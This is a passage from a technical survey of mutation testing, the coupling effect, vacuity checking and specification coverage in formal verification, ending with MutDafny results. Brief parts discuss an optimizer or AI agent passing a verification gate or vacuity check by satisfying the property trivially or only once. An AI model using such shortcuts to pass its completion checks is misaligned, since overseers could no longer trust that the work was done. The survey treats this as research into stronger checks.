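If h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, nᵐ functions could replace it. The equation fixes the output for one input and leaves the others free, so nᵐ⁻¹ of these functions satisfy it. The probability of masking is therefore nᵐ⁻¹/nᵐ = 1/n, and κ = 1 − 1/n. In the numeric example, the first fault makes the first step produce 2 instead of 4. To hide this, the faulty second step has to turn 2 into 8. Multiplying by 4 does this, but only 1/n of all possible functions map 2 to 8.

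1/n is about one in four billion if the result is a 32-bit integer, but one half if the result is yes or no. So the bound is reassuring for programs with many possible results, but nearly worthless for a single test of a program like the leap-year check.

The new theory answers some criticisms of Wah's model better than others. It allows inputs and outputs of different types, and its bound depends on the number of possible outputs. It also removes the penalty for long chains. Gopinath and colleagues combine each sound function with a faulty neighbour, and if all the functions have the same number of possible values, n, the probability of masking is 1/n however long the chain is. They get the same figure for common kinds of loop.

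The objection about the sorting routine is harder to answer, because the derivation still treats all replacement functions as equally likely. Gopinath and colleagues argue that masking should be even rarer when the replacement's text is close to that of the original function h. The original h did not mask the wrong value, and a slightly altered h will usually give the same output for that value. This is plausible, but they admit that they cannot assign probabilities to the cases and that the belief needs testing. They also cite a study by Androutsopoulos and colleagues in which, for one test in ten, an error inside the program failed to reach the output. That study didn't look at pairs of faults, but it suggests that real code masks wrong values far more often than a random function would.

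The theory does not cover faults that cannot be separated. For example, suppose a function swaps two values by returning (y, x). Replacing y with x gives (x, x), and replacing x with y gives (y, y), but making both changes gives (x, y), which returns the values unswapped. Gopinath and colleagues show that no pair of steps, each containing one of the faults, can reproduce this behaviour. They call this a strong interaction and treat the result as a new, atomic fault. A test with the values 1 and 2 happens to kill all three variants, but the theory does not guarantee this.

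### Experiments with combined faults

In experiments published in 1989 and 1992, Offutt tested the coupling effect by measuring whether tests for mutants with one change also kill mutants with several. Gopinath and colleagues summarize his results and earlier work by Lipton and others as showing that the tests killed up to 99% of all mutants with two changes and 99% of a sample with three. In a program with 1,000 mutants, which form almost 500,000 pairs, a 99% kill rate would still leave about 5,000 pairs undetected, although some of those would be equivalent to the original program.

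Offutt distinguished the general claim that simple faults are coupled to complicated faults from the narrower claim that simple mutants are coupled to complicated mutants. The experiments support the narrower claim, but programmers' faults need not be combinations of the changes that a mutation tool makes.

To test the general claim, Gopinath and colleagues used 25 Java projects from the Apache Commons collection. They undid past changes to each project one at a time in the latest version, keeping the changes whose reversal compiled and made at least one test fail. They then undid 1,126 random pairs of these changes. They estimated κ at 0.999, meaning that about 99.9% of the tests that failed when either change was undone alone also failed when both were undone. In the mathematics library, they combined up to 64 changes. On average, 220 tests failed when the 64 changes were undone separately.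 When the changes were undone together, three of those tests passed and about two others failed.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Two changes picked at random from a large library often affect unrelated functions, in which case they cannot mask each other. Gopinath and colleagues used every change that met their criteria, so many of the changes may not have been bug fixes. The overall estimate also gives most weight to combinations that make many tests fail. In BeanUtils, which contributed at most ten pairs, an average of 4.8 tests failed for the separate changes but only 1.6 for the pair.

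### Coupling to real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) asked whether real faults are coupled to mutants. They collected 357 faults from five Java programs and checked by hand that the faulty and fixed versions of each differed only in the repair. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that were identical except for one test, which exposed the fault. They then generated mutants of the fixed code and counted a fault as coupled if the extra test killed at least one mutant that the rest of the suite had left alive.

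By this measure, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled to mutants. Part of the effect comes from tests reaching new code. The extra test raised the mutation score in 94% of the pairs where it ran statements that no other test had run, but in only 59% of the other pairs. In those other pairs, it killed only two additional mutants on average.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues repeated the analysis at Google in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), using 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go. They generated almost 400,000 mutants of the lines that the bug fixes affected. They counted a mutant as coupled to a bug if it survived the buggy version's tests but not the tests that came with the fix. They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 bugs (69%). The agreement with the earlier figure is impressive given the different languages and code, although Just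 and Fraser worked on both studies.

Both groups examined uncoupled faults by hand to find out why no mutant matched them. Just and colleagues looked at all 95 of theirs, and Petrović and colleagues at a random 50 of their 459.

| Reason | Just and colleagues | Petrović and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An existing mutation operator is too weak | 25 | 14 |
| A mutation operator is missing | 7 | 13 |
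| No suitable operator exists | 63 | 23 |

Better tools could deal with the faults in the first two rows. Twelve of the 25 in the first row involved statements such as "return" or "break", which tools avoid deleting because the result often doesn't compile. Others involved swapped or missing arguments in a method call. The faults in the last row make up 18% of all those that Just and colleagues studied. If the sample from Google is representative, the share at Google is about 14%.

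The measure used in both studies has a weakness because it reverses the direction of the coupling effect. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that tests which kill the mutants will detect the fault. The studies show that a test which detects the fault also kills some mutant that had survived. If that mutant deletes a whole block of code, nearly any test that checks the block's result will kill it, while the fault may only appear for one unusual input. A developer who wrote a test for the mutant could miss the fault.

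Petrović and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is valid only if tests written for mutants are about as effective as other tests. In support, they report that fewer new mutants survived in files where Google's tool had more often shown surviving mutants to developers. But this evidence also uses mutants to measure test quality, so it cannot establish that the tests find real faults.

A stricter definition of coupling gives a lower figure. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, call a mutant strongly coupled to a fault if both make exactly the same tests fail, with the same errors or failed assertions. They used 144 faults from Defects4J, which grew out of Just and colleagues' work, and 32,002 mutants of the repaired lines. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled, and 51% of the faults had at least one such mutant. Gay and Salahirad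 excluded faults whose repaired lines produced no mutants, so the share among all faults is probably lower.

### Mutation score and the number of tests

A more direct approach is to check whether test suites with higher mutation scores find more real faults. Just and colleagues compared about 35,000 automatically generated suites and found a correlation that was usually moderate or strong. In all but one program, it was stronger than the correlation between fault detection and the share of statements that the tests run.

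However, they did not account for the number of tests. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more faults simply because it contains more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, therefore drew thousands of random suites for each of 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when they were all the same size.

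High scores were still useful, however. Among test suites of equal size, Papadakis and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 10% with a random selection. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the Java faults, by an average of 11%, and for 59 of the C faults, by an average of 46%. They found no significant improvement for the remaining 40% of Java faults and 13% of C faults. The correlation may have been weak because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault, so the rest mostly added noise to the score.

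In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), four of whom also wrote the 2014 study, object to holding test suite size constant. They argue that developers who try to kill more mutants write more tests, so a larger suite is part of how the method works, not a separate cause that an experiment should remove. They also cite earlier findings that small suites with high scores and large suites with low scores are rare in practice.

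The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a developer wants to know whether writing tests until the mutants are killed will find more faults, the growth of the suite should count as part of the effect, as Chen and colleagues maintain. The results of Papadakis and colleagues are more relevant to comparing two existing suites of the same size, where a moderate difference in score is weak evidence of which is better.

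Coupling may also be too weak for finer comparisons. In *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) compared eight methods of ordering tests to reveal faults early, using the same 357 faults as Just and colleagues. The methods looked about 20% better on mutants than on real faults, unless the researchers first removed mutants that were trivial to kill or redundant. The best method on mutants was not always the best on real faults.

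### Wrong algorithms

Just and colleagues could find no suitable operator for 63 faults. A tool cannot produce these faults by applying a general rule to one place in the correct code. In 37 cases, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, and the repair rewrote or modified it. Seven faults consisted of superfluous code, such as a special case that should not have existed. To imitate one of these, a tool would have to invent such code and add it to the correct program.

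In other cases the change was small but required knowledge that general rules don't encode. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This fails when computer arithmetic returns zero for a product that is too large or too small to represent. Another program contained the wrong code for a single accented letter. Mutation operators that replace a constant normally insert a standard value such as 0, and there are far too many other values to try. Fixed operators will not produce these faults, but a language model that writes mutants might produce some of them.

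Petrović and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the bugs at Google. They write that mutation testing can help assess whether a program implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the correct one.

Composite-fault theory does not fill this gap. It gives the probability that another fault hides one that some test detects on its own. A program built on the wrong algorithm may contain no such separate fault. Token-by-token changes could turn the right program into the wrong one, but they would interact strongly, as in the swap example. The theory then treats the whole difference as a single atomic fault, and it does not bound the probability that the tests miss an atomic fault.

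The leap-year program illustrates this. Eight simple mutants of the correct condition each reverse one of its three comparisons, change its "and" to "or" or its "or" to "and", or delete one of its three clauses. The four tests from the earlier example kill all eight, but they also accept the condition "Y = 2000 or Y = 2024".

This program passed the tests because whoever wrote it copied the two years from them, not by accident. If all functions were equally likely, a random yes-or-no function would have one chance in two of passing each test and a 1/16 chance of passing them all.

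## Vacuity: properties that hold for an empty reason

Unlike mutation testing, which changes the implementation, vacuity checking changes the specification. It makes one part of the specification much harder to satisfy. If the implementation still satisfies the changed specification, that part played no role in the original proof. The technique comes from model checking, where specifications describe how a system behaves over time.

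### Model checking and the request property

A model checker takes a system with finitely many states, such as a circuit, and a property, and determines whether every possible execution of the system has the property. If one doesn't, the tool returns it as a counterexample. Circuits have no natural end point, so an execution is an infinite sequence of moments, at each of which every signal is either true or false. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes such sequences with the usual "and", "or" and "not" and a few operators:

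- G p: p is true now and at every later moment;
- F p: p is true now or at some later moment;
- X p: p is true at the next moment;
- p U q: q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment until then.

"Every request is eventually granted" is written in temporal logic as G(req → F grant). An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a system in which no request ever occurs satisfies this property, even if it could never grant anything. Requests to a hardware circuit come from outside it, so the engineer has to tell the model checker which inputs are possible. In hardware, the usual cause of this problem is a mistake in that description, which can rule out every request.

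### Definitions of vacuity

The oldest notion of vacuity is antecedent failure, where a property of the form G(p → q) holds because p is never true in any execution. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman (2008) trace it to Beatty and Bryant's 1994 work on verifying a microprocessor.

Beer and colleagues gave a general definition of vacuity that also covers properties that aren't implications. Suppose a system M satisfies a formula φ, and let ψ be a subformula of φ (a part that is itself a formula). The subformula ψ does not affect φ in M if M also satisfies every formula obtained by replacing ψ with another formula. M satisfies φ vacuously if at least one subformula of φ does not affect φ in M.

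Nobody can try infinitely many replacements, but Kupferman and Vardi showed that one is enough if each occurrence of a subformula is treated separately. An occurrence has positive polarity if it stands under an even number of negations, and negative polarity if it stands under an odd number. The left side of an implication counts as negated, because p → q means "not p, or q". The test replaces a positive occurrence by "false" and a negative one by "true". Either way the result is the hardest version of the formula to satisfy, so a system that satisfies it would satisfy the formula with anything else in that place. For the request property there are two replacements:

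- "false" for grant gives G(req → F false), which simplifies to G ¬req, "there is never a request";
- "true" for req gives G F grant, "grants keep coming forever".

Only single signals need testing, because if a larger part of the formula makes no difference, neither does any signal inside it. Testing therefore takes at most one extra model-checking run for each occurrence of a signal.

A vacuity test that replaces each occurrence of a subformula separately can miss a formula that is true in every system, such as G(p → p). Replacing the left p with true gives G p, and replacing the right p with false gives G ¬p. A system in which p is sometimes true and sometimes false satisfies neither, so the test does not flag the original formula as vacuous.

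Armoni and colleagues replace all occurrences of ψ at once by a new signal x, and require the formula to hold however x behaves:

M satisfies ∀x. φ[ψ ← x].

Here φ[ψ ← x] is φ with x in place of ψ, and "∀x" covers every way of making x true or false at each moment. ∀x. G(x → x) always holds, so p correctly counts as irrelevant under this version.

The quantified definition is also stricter than Beer and colleagues' definition about what counts as making no difference. Suppose a circuit's signals never change, and the property is G(p ↔ X p), "p always keeps its value". Any formula about this circuit also keeps its value, so replacing p with another formula can't make the property fail, and p does not affect the property under Beer and colleagues' definition. The quantified definition replaces p with a variable x that can be true now and false at the next moment, so the property can fail and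 p does affect it. This seems the better answer for a property about p staying constant.

The polarity test can still find redundancies that the quantified version misses. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues give the example grant ∨ (up U grant). The first "grant" is redundant because up U grant is already true if there is a grant now. The polarity test finds this redundancy, but replacing both occurrences of "grant" together does not. Fisman and colleagues conclude from experience that no single definition is better than all the others.

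### One check, step by step

System A receives no requests and never issues a grant. System B may receive requests at any time, but it ignores them and issues a grant at every second moment. System C may also receive requests at any time, and it issues a grant at the moment after each request and at no other time.

| System | G(req → F grant) | G ¬req | G F grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | holds | holds | fails | vacuous |
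| B | holds | fails | holds | vacuous |
| C | holds | fails | fails | not vacuous |

For system C, the model checker first proves the original property. It then checks G ¬req and returns a counterexample, which can be any execution with a request. Finally, it checks G F grant and returns an execution in which the grants stop. An execution with a request at moment 1, a grant at moment 2, and neither from moment 3 onwards can serve as the counterexample in both checks. It satisfies the original property but violates both of the harder ones.

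Beer and colleagues call such an execution an interesting witness. An engineer can read it to see whether the property works as intended, which a result of "holds" doesn't show.

System A is a case of antecedent failure. In System B the antecedent does hold, since requests arrive and grants follow them, but the property is vacuous because the grants would have come anyway. This may be a bug, or the scheduler may sensibly give each client a turn whether or not it has made a request.

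### Vacuity in every system

All of these results depend on the system. Fisman and colleagues ask when a formula is vacuous whatever the system, which matters if engineers write the specification before anything exists to check. They call a formula inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to one of its own strengthened versions. Their example is

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant).

One half of the formula covers the moments when the system is busy and the other half covers the rest, so the value of "busy" doesn't matter and the whole formula is equivalent to G F grant. An inherently vacuous formula can therefore still be a demanding requirement, as this one is, but whoever wrote it probably expected "busy" to make a difference.

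One could also call a formula φ inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to requiring a single subformula to be irrelevant in all those systems, even though it seems to allow a different one in each. Suppose that no single subformula is irrelevant in all the systems that satisfy φ. Then each of its k subformulas matters in some system that satisfies φ. Combine these k systems into one that may start in any of them. The combined system satisfies φ because each of its parts does, and every subformula matters in at least one part. So the combined system satisfies φ non-vacuously, which means φ is not inherently vacuous under the first definition either.

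The proof needs systems with more than one possible execution. A system with only one execution must make p or q true at the start to satisfy "p or q" there, and the other is then irrelevant. Every such system that satisfies the formula therefore does so vacuously, even though the formula is not equivalent to any stronger version of itself.

Such formulas occur in practice. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) found that inherent vacuities were common in benchmark specifications written in GR(1), a format from which tools can construct a system automatically. Removing the redundant parts sometimes made the construction much faster.

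### Other kinds of empty proof

People also use "vacuous" for three defects that have nothing to do with a particular implementation. Each needs its own test.

| Defect | Example | What passes | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous satisfaction | every request is granted, in a system without requests | this system, though others may fail | strengthen the specification and check again |
| Unsatisfiable precondition | n > 0 and n < 0 | every program | look for an input that the precondition allows |
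| Postcondition that is always true | result ≥ 0 or result < 0 | every program | look for a result that would violate it |
| Contradictory assumptions | one assumption makes a list empty, another gives it a first element | every statement | try to prove "false" from the assumptions |

*VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications that language models write for Rust programs, explains the two middle rows. A program meets a specification if every permitted input leads to a permitted result. If the specification permits no inputs, or permits every result, every program meets it.

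Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot, because each one may be reasonable by itself. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a project that translates mathematics into the proof language Lean. One theorem concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. When the formal statement was translated back into ordinary language, it was judged faithful to the original. But its assumptions about the order of the zeros and the completeness of the list of zeros contradicted each other, so any conclusion would have followed from them. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion.

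This is close to Beer and colleagues' definition, with the theorem's conclusion as the subformula. However, the check reruns only one proof. If that proof works through the real conclusion step by step, it will fail when the placeholder replaces the conclusion, even if the assumptions are contradictory and another proof would have used the contradiction.

A missing postcondition has the same effect as one that is always true. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method that writes Dafny programs and then translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 attempts (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved termination and some other properties, but nothing general about their results.

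Another 3.4% had a postcondition that did not refer to any definition in the separate specification file, and only 1.9% had one that did. Despite the title of their paper, Vempaty and colleagues warn against treating the missing reference as proof of vacuity. A postcondition written out in full may be meaningful, and a reference to a definition that is always true is worthless. The figures are also weak evidence of the model's ability to write postconditions, because the example in its prompt had none. It listed expected results instead, which Dafny assumes to be correct during verification and checks only when the program runs.

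### How often vacuous passes occur in industry

Beer and colleagues report in their 2001 article, *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, that in their experience typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first formal-verification runs of a new hardware design. They add that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. Ball and Kupferman quote the article, and 20% is the figure usually given.

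The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from practice, not the result of a designed study, and it is given without a range or the number of designs or specifications behind it. It covers only the first runs, when descriptions of the environment are new and likely to contain mistakes. It is not an estimate of the share of vacuous properties in finished hardware or in software.

The word "always" does not hold for vacuity in general. In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, who also co-wrote the 2001 article, Copty and colleagues note that, according to published studies, verification engineers do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. One reason may be that the original algorithm handled only a restricted class of formulas, while later definitions cover far more, including harmless cases such as the scheduler that takes turns.

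Ben-David and colleagues therefore went back to a narrower notion, temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over time. For example, a property might apply only after a request has lasted three time steps, when no request in the system ever lasts that long. In their experience this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem, and their tool detects it with almost no extra running time.

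Hardware engineers take vacuity seriously enough that most industrial model-checking tools include vacuity detection, according to *Timed vacuity*, a paper that extends vacuity detection to properties with time limits.

### Vacuity in testing

A test suite runs only some of a system's executions. If part of a specification doesn't affect whether the suite passes, either that part makes no difference anywhere in the system or the tests missed the executions where it would. Ball and Kupferman call the first case strong vacuity and the second weak vacuity. Strong vacuity is the notion used in model checking, and it suggests that the system or the specification is wrong. Weak vacuity may only mean that the suite needs more tests.

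They work this out for three forms of specification:

- For an LTL formula, the tester makes the same replacements as before and checks them on the tested executions only.
- A monitor is a small automaton that runs alongside the system and gets stuck when the system breaks a rule. A suite passes vacuously if it would still pass after the removal of one of the monitor's transitions.
- A specification can also be a program that receives the input and the output of a procedure and returns true or false. A suite passes vacuously if one of this program's branches could return false instead without changing any verdict.

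If the monitor is deterministic, the tester only has to mark each transition the tests use and then look for unmarked ones. The same method works for the branches of a specification program. Ordinary coverage tools do this for the implementation, but it is new to do it for the specification, which often has a different structure.

One of Ball and Kupferman's examples is a circuit that should acknowledge each request immediately or within the next two moments. Because of a bug, it sends acknowledgements only at moments when there is also a request, so if it doesn't acknowledge a request immediately, it needs another request before it can do so. Ball and Kupferman give three tests that pass and together use every transition of the circuit. But the tests never use the monitor's transition for an acknowledgement without a simultaneous request. Anyone who investigates why will try a single request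 with no further requests, and will find that the circuit never acknowledges it.

In another example, a procedure should replace every 01 in a string with 21. When it meets two zeros in a row, it copies both and moves past them, so it misses a 01 that starts at the second zero and leaves 001 unchanged instead of returning 021. The input 0110100 exercises every branch of the procedure and gives the right output, 2112100. But this test doesn't reach a separate branch in the specification program, for inputs that start with 001 and outputs that start with 021. The simplest test aimed at that branch is the input 001, which exposes the bug.

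But a tester could reach that branch with 0001. The procedure copies the first two zeros, finds 01 next, and correctly returns 0021. The specification program compares the strings one zero at a time, so it passes through the branch, and every verdict is "true". The unused branch is a clue about where to look, but a test that reaches it can still miss the bug.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) applies the term "vacuity" to gates, the hand-written commands and test suites that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. A gate can pass without constraining anything, and the paper reports that no automatic tool detects this. Ball and Kupferman's method would cover part of the problem, since a gate written as a program has branches that a tool can mark. It would not help with a gate that only runs one command and checks that it succeeded.

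### What vacuity checking assumes about the producer

Vacuity checking doesn't rely on the competent programmer hypothesis. A mutation score is based on a sample of wrong programs, so its usefulness depends on whether the producer's errors resemble that sample or are coupled to it. A vacuity check uses only the implementation the producer delivered. A finding that part of the specification made no difference to that implementation holds whether the producer was a careful engineer, a search algorithm or a language model.

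The check assumes that the person who wrote the specification meant every part of it to matter. It raises a false alarm when they repeated themselves for clarity or when the system does more than they asked. This assumption is about how people write requirements, so it stays the same regardless of who or what produces the code.

The common-elements specification shows what the check can and cannot do. Its two postconditions require that anything in the result is in both arrays, and that no element occurs twice in the result. Four methods satisfy it:

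| What the method returns | Correct? | First postcondition | Second postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| every shared element | yes | not vacuous | not vacuous |
| always the empty list | no | vacuous | vacuous |
| at most one shared element | no | not vacuous | vacuous |
| at most two shared elements | no | not vacuous | not vacuous |

Strengthening the first postcondition gives "nothing is in the result", which only the method that always returns the empty list satisfies. Strengthening the second gives "the result never has two positions to compare", which the method that stops after one element also satisfies. None of the four methods satisfies any of the other possible replacements.

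The correct method satisfies both postconditions non-vacuously, even though the specification is weak enough to accept the other three methods. Running the vacuity check on the correct method would therefore not warn an engineer that the specification is missing anything. The check does give a warning on the method that always returns the empty list, which Dafny accepts.

A vacuity check is useful against an optimizer, meaning any process that keeps whatever passes verification. If the specification is "every file that the program opens is eventually closed", the simplest program opens no files. The verifier accepts it, but the vacuity check shows that the closing requirement had no effect on the result. The check can detect this shortcut even if nobody anticipated it or included it among the mutants. The shortcut is available only when the program controls the condition. A circuit cannot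 stop requests from arriving, but it can still issue grants regardless of them, as system B does.

The vacuity check offers little protection, however, because one witness is enough to show that a part of the specification matters. A program that opens and closes a single file at startup and then skips all the work that needs files still passes. So does the method that stops after two shared elements. An optimizer that also has to pass the vacuity check can trigger the property once, which is nearly as easy as never triggering it.

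The check also cannot find a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models write specifications for Rust programs, includes a task in which the two numbers of each pair must have no common factor above 1. One model's specification required only that the numbers not both be even, so it wrongly accepts 3 and 6. If a program sometimes puts an even number first and sometimes second, both halves of that condition matter, and the check reports nothing. Because the check replaces parts of a specification, it can expose unnecessary parts but not missing ones. Finding missing requirements means changing the system instead of the formula. According to Alastair Reid's notes (2021) on Kupferman's *Sanity checks in formal verification* (2006), the paper makes this distinction between coverage, which changes the system, and vacuity, which changes the formula.

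## Changing the implementation to measure a specification

Test coverage measures which parts of a system the tests reached. A model checker examines every execution, so it is more useful to measure which parts the proof depended on. To find these, a tool alters one part of the implementation and verifies the result against the unchanged specification. If verification fails, the specification constrains that part; if it succeeds, the specification allows both the original and the altered behaviour. The specification's mutation coverage is the set of parts whose alteration makes verification fail.

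In *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999) proposed such a measure because even an exhaustive check misses a bug that violates none of the verified properties. Ball and Kupferman add that the designer often writes the specification too, and is likely to overlook the same behaviour in both the design and the specification.

### Coverage of a state machine

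Let M be a finite-state machine that satisfies a formula φ, let w be one of its states, and let q be an output signal. The formula φ q-covers w if reversing the value of q in w, and changing nothing else, produces a machine that no longer satisfies φ. Under Hoskote and colleagues' definition, a state is covered if φ q-covers it for at least one output q.

The machine below is similar to an example in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2003). It starts in the idle state and issues grants to two users. The property is G(grant1 → F grant2), which means that whenever user 1 gets a grant, user 2 gets one at that moment or later. The last two columns show the result of checking the property after reversing one signal in one state.

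| State | Next state | True signals | Reverse grant1 | Reverse grant2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle or first | none | fails | holds vacuously |
| first | early or wait | grant1 | holds vacuously | holds |
| early | last | grant2 | holds | holds |
| wait | last | none | holds | holds |
| last | idle | grant2 | holds | fails |

Reversing grant2 in the last state breaks the property because the machine can go through the first, wait and last states and then stay idle forever, so user 2 never gets a grant. Reversing grant1 in the idle state breaks it because a machine that never leaves that state keeps giving grants only to user 1. The formula therefore covers two of the five states.

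Reversing grant2 in the early state takes a grant away from user 2, but the property still holds because the last state provides another. On this route, user 2 gets two grants and user 1 gets one. Chockler and colleagues point out that their formula does not relate the two users' numbers of grants, and that an uncovered state like this may indicate a missing requirement. The state could also be a harmless extra or a bug in the machine, and only someone who knows the machine's purpose can decide which.

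If grant1 is reversed in the first state, user 1 never gets a grant and the property holds vacuously. Chockler and colleagues therefore distinguish falsity coverage, where the altered machine violates the formula, from vacuity coverage, where it satisfies the formula only vacuously. Counting both raises the number of covered states to three out of five.

Vacuity coverage is needed when the alteration removes executions, as disabling a branch does. A formula that holds for all executions of a program also holds for any subset of them, so falsity coverage would count every such branch as uncovered. Vacuity coverage checks whether the formula has become vacuous, which shows whether it depended on the missing branch.

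The choice of alterations also matters. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi argue in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that a tool should never alter input signals, since the environment controls them and can produce every value anyway. They also distinguish reversing a signal in one state from fixing it at 0 or 1 throughout the circuit. They criticize Hoskote and colleagues' fast algorithm for departing from the definition above and giving different results for equivalent formulas. The algorithm can report that an always-true formula covers some states, although such a formula constrains nothing.

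### The duality with vacuity

Researchers call coverage and vacuity dual notions. A coverage check alters the system, while a vacuity check alters the specification. In both cases, if verification still succeeds, the original result did not depend on the altered part. In practice, neither check replaces the other. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, part of the documentation for its smart contract verifier, recommends vacuity checks but warns that they are not a good measure of coverage and refers users to mutation testing for that purpose.

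*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) applies the duality to Dafny without generating mutants. Dafny's solver proves a statement by showing that its negation leads to a contradiction, and it can list the facts it used. Tomb and Joshi label each part of the program and its specification, then check which labels are missing from the list. A missing assumption was not needed for the proof, while a missing assignment is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification.

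One of their examples is a binary search without a postcondition. Dafny then checks little more than whether the array indices stay within range. The proof uses the line that calculates the midpoint but neither of the lines that return a result, so the method could return any number and still pass verification.

A part counts as covered if even one change to it would make verification fail. In the common-elements method, the statement that appends an element is covered because appending an arbitrary value would break the first postcondition, but the method would still verify if the statement were deleted. A list of covered parts would therefore not reveal this flaw in the specification, but the mutant that deletes the block does.

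### Orders among mutations

A vacuity check needs to try only the hardest replacement of a subformula, and mutations of circuits allow a similar shortcut. *Attention-based Coverage Metrics* (Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman) describes three mutations of a control signal. Two of them, called stuck-at faults, fix the signal at 0 or at 1. The third frees the signal, making it an input that can take any value at any moment.

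The freed circuit can do everything that either stuck circuit can do, since the environment may supply 0 every time or 1 every time. If the freed circuit satisfies an LTL formula, both stuck circuits must satisfy it too, so there is no need to check them. But both stuck circuits can satisfy a formula that the freed circuit violates, such as G(p ↔ X p), which requires p to keep its value.

Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008), in *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, study such relations in general for mutations of finite-state systems. Their case study uses these relations to generate tighter specifications automatically and to reason about the coverage of fault-tolerant circuits.

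If the system still satisfies a strengthened formula, that formula is a tighter specification that has already been verified. When several strengthened formulas hold, they can be ordered to find the strongest. Someone still has to decide whether to adopt it, since the system may do more than anyone wants to require.

In a fault-tolerant circuit, a surviving mutant can show that the design works rather than that the specification is weak. Suppose a circuit stores a bit in three latches (one-bit memory elements) and outputs the majority value. If one latch is stuck, the output stays the same, so every correct specification of the output accepts the mutant, which lowers coverage. *Verification-Guided Soft Error Resilience* (Seshia, Li and Mitra, 2007) uses model checking to find the latches that a designer must protect for the circuit to satisfy its specification. But if the specification is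 missing a requirement, a fault in an important latch may survive, and the designer will leave that latch unprotected.

Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman report that users typically face an overwhelming number of uncovered mutations, many of them false alarms, and may stop looking at the results. Suppose a circuit keeps its grant signal on for three moments after a request. Reversing the signal at any one of these moments leaves two grants, so the property "every request is eventually granted" still holds and covers none of the three mutations. They propose reversing the signal for the whole block at once, which makes the property fail.

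They tried this on a model of a PCI bus, which connects the components of a computer. One transaction lasted from cycle 9 to cycle 17, and the traditional method would have reported each of these cycles as uncovered. The new method reported a single uncovered block. The block was uncovered because the property only required some transaction to follow a permission, and a later transaction also met that requirement.

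### MutDafny

Amaral and colleagues built MutDafny to measure the specifications of Dafny programs, as coverage tools do for circuits. They collected 147 mutation operators from tools for six other languages and kept 30, after removing operators that don't fit Dafny, produce only equivalent mutants or duplicate others.

They derived ten more operators from the history of Dafny projects. They searched 112 public repositories for commits whose messages suggested a bug fix, read all 1,475 of them, and reversed recurring fixes to create the operators. For example, if programmers often replace a wrong variable with the right one, the operator replaces the right variable with another of the same type. Other new operators swap two arguments of a call or two neighbouring statements.

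They ran the 40 operators on 794 programs with about 43,000 lines in total, most of them from DafnyBench. This produced 118,458 mutants.

| Result | 30 standard operators | 10 from bug fixes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 62,886 | 13,631 | 76,517 |
| Survived | 23,635 | 6,824 | 30,459 |
| Invalid | 9,920 | 1,076 | 10,996 |
| Verifier ran out of time | 344 | 142 | 486 |
| Killed, as a share of killed and surviving | 72.7% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

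Amaral and colleagues report an average mutation score of 82%. This is higher than the 71.5% in the table because they calculated a score for each program and then averaged the scores. A program with five mutants counts as much in their average as one with 500, so the higher figure means that programs with many mutants tended to score lower. Both figures count equivalent mutants as survivors.

Nearly two thirds of the survivors were in code without postconditions of its own. Such code is common in Dafny, where a small function often has no contract and the specification of the method that calls it has to catch any fault. The other 11,035 survivors were in methods with postconditions, where a survivor is a more direct sign of a weak specification. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and examined all 284 survivors of this kind, which took one person eight hours:

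- 77 (27%) pointed to a weak specification, and strengthening it killed them;
- 157 (55%) were equivalent to the original;
- 50 (18%) remained undecided.

The 77 mutants pointed to only five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

| What the method should do | What the specification fails to require | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a value into a search tree | that the new tree contains the value | 25 |
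| Add up the common divisors of two numbers | that the sum includes all of them | 27 |
| List the elements of one array that are missing from another | that the list includes all of them | 12 |
| List the elements common to two arrays | that the list includes all of them | 2 |
| List the common elements (another program) | that the list includes all of them | 11 |

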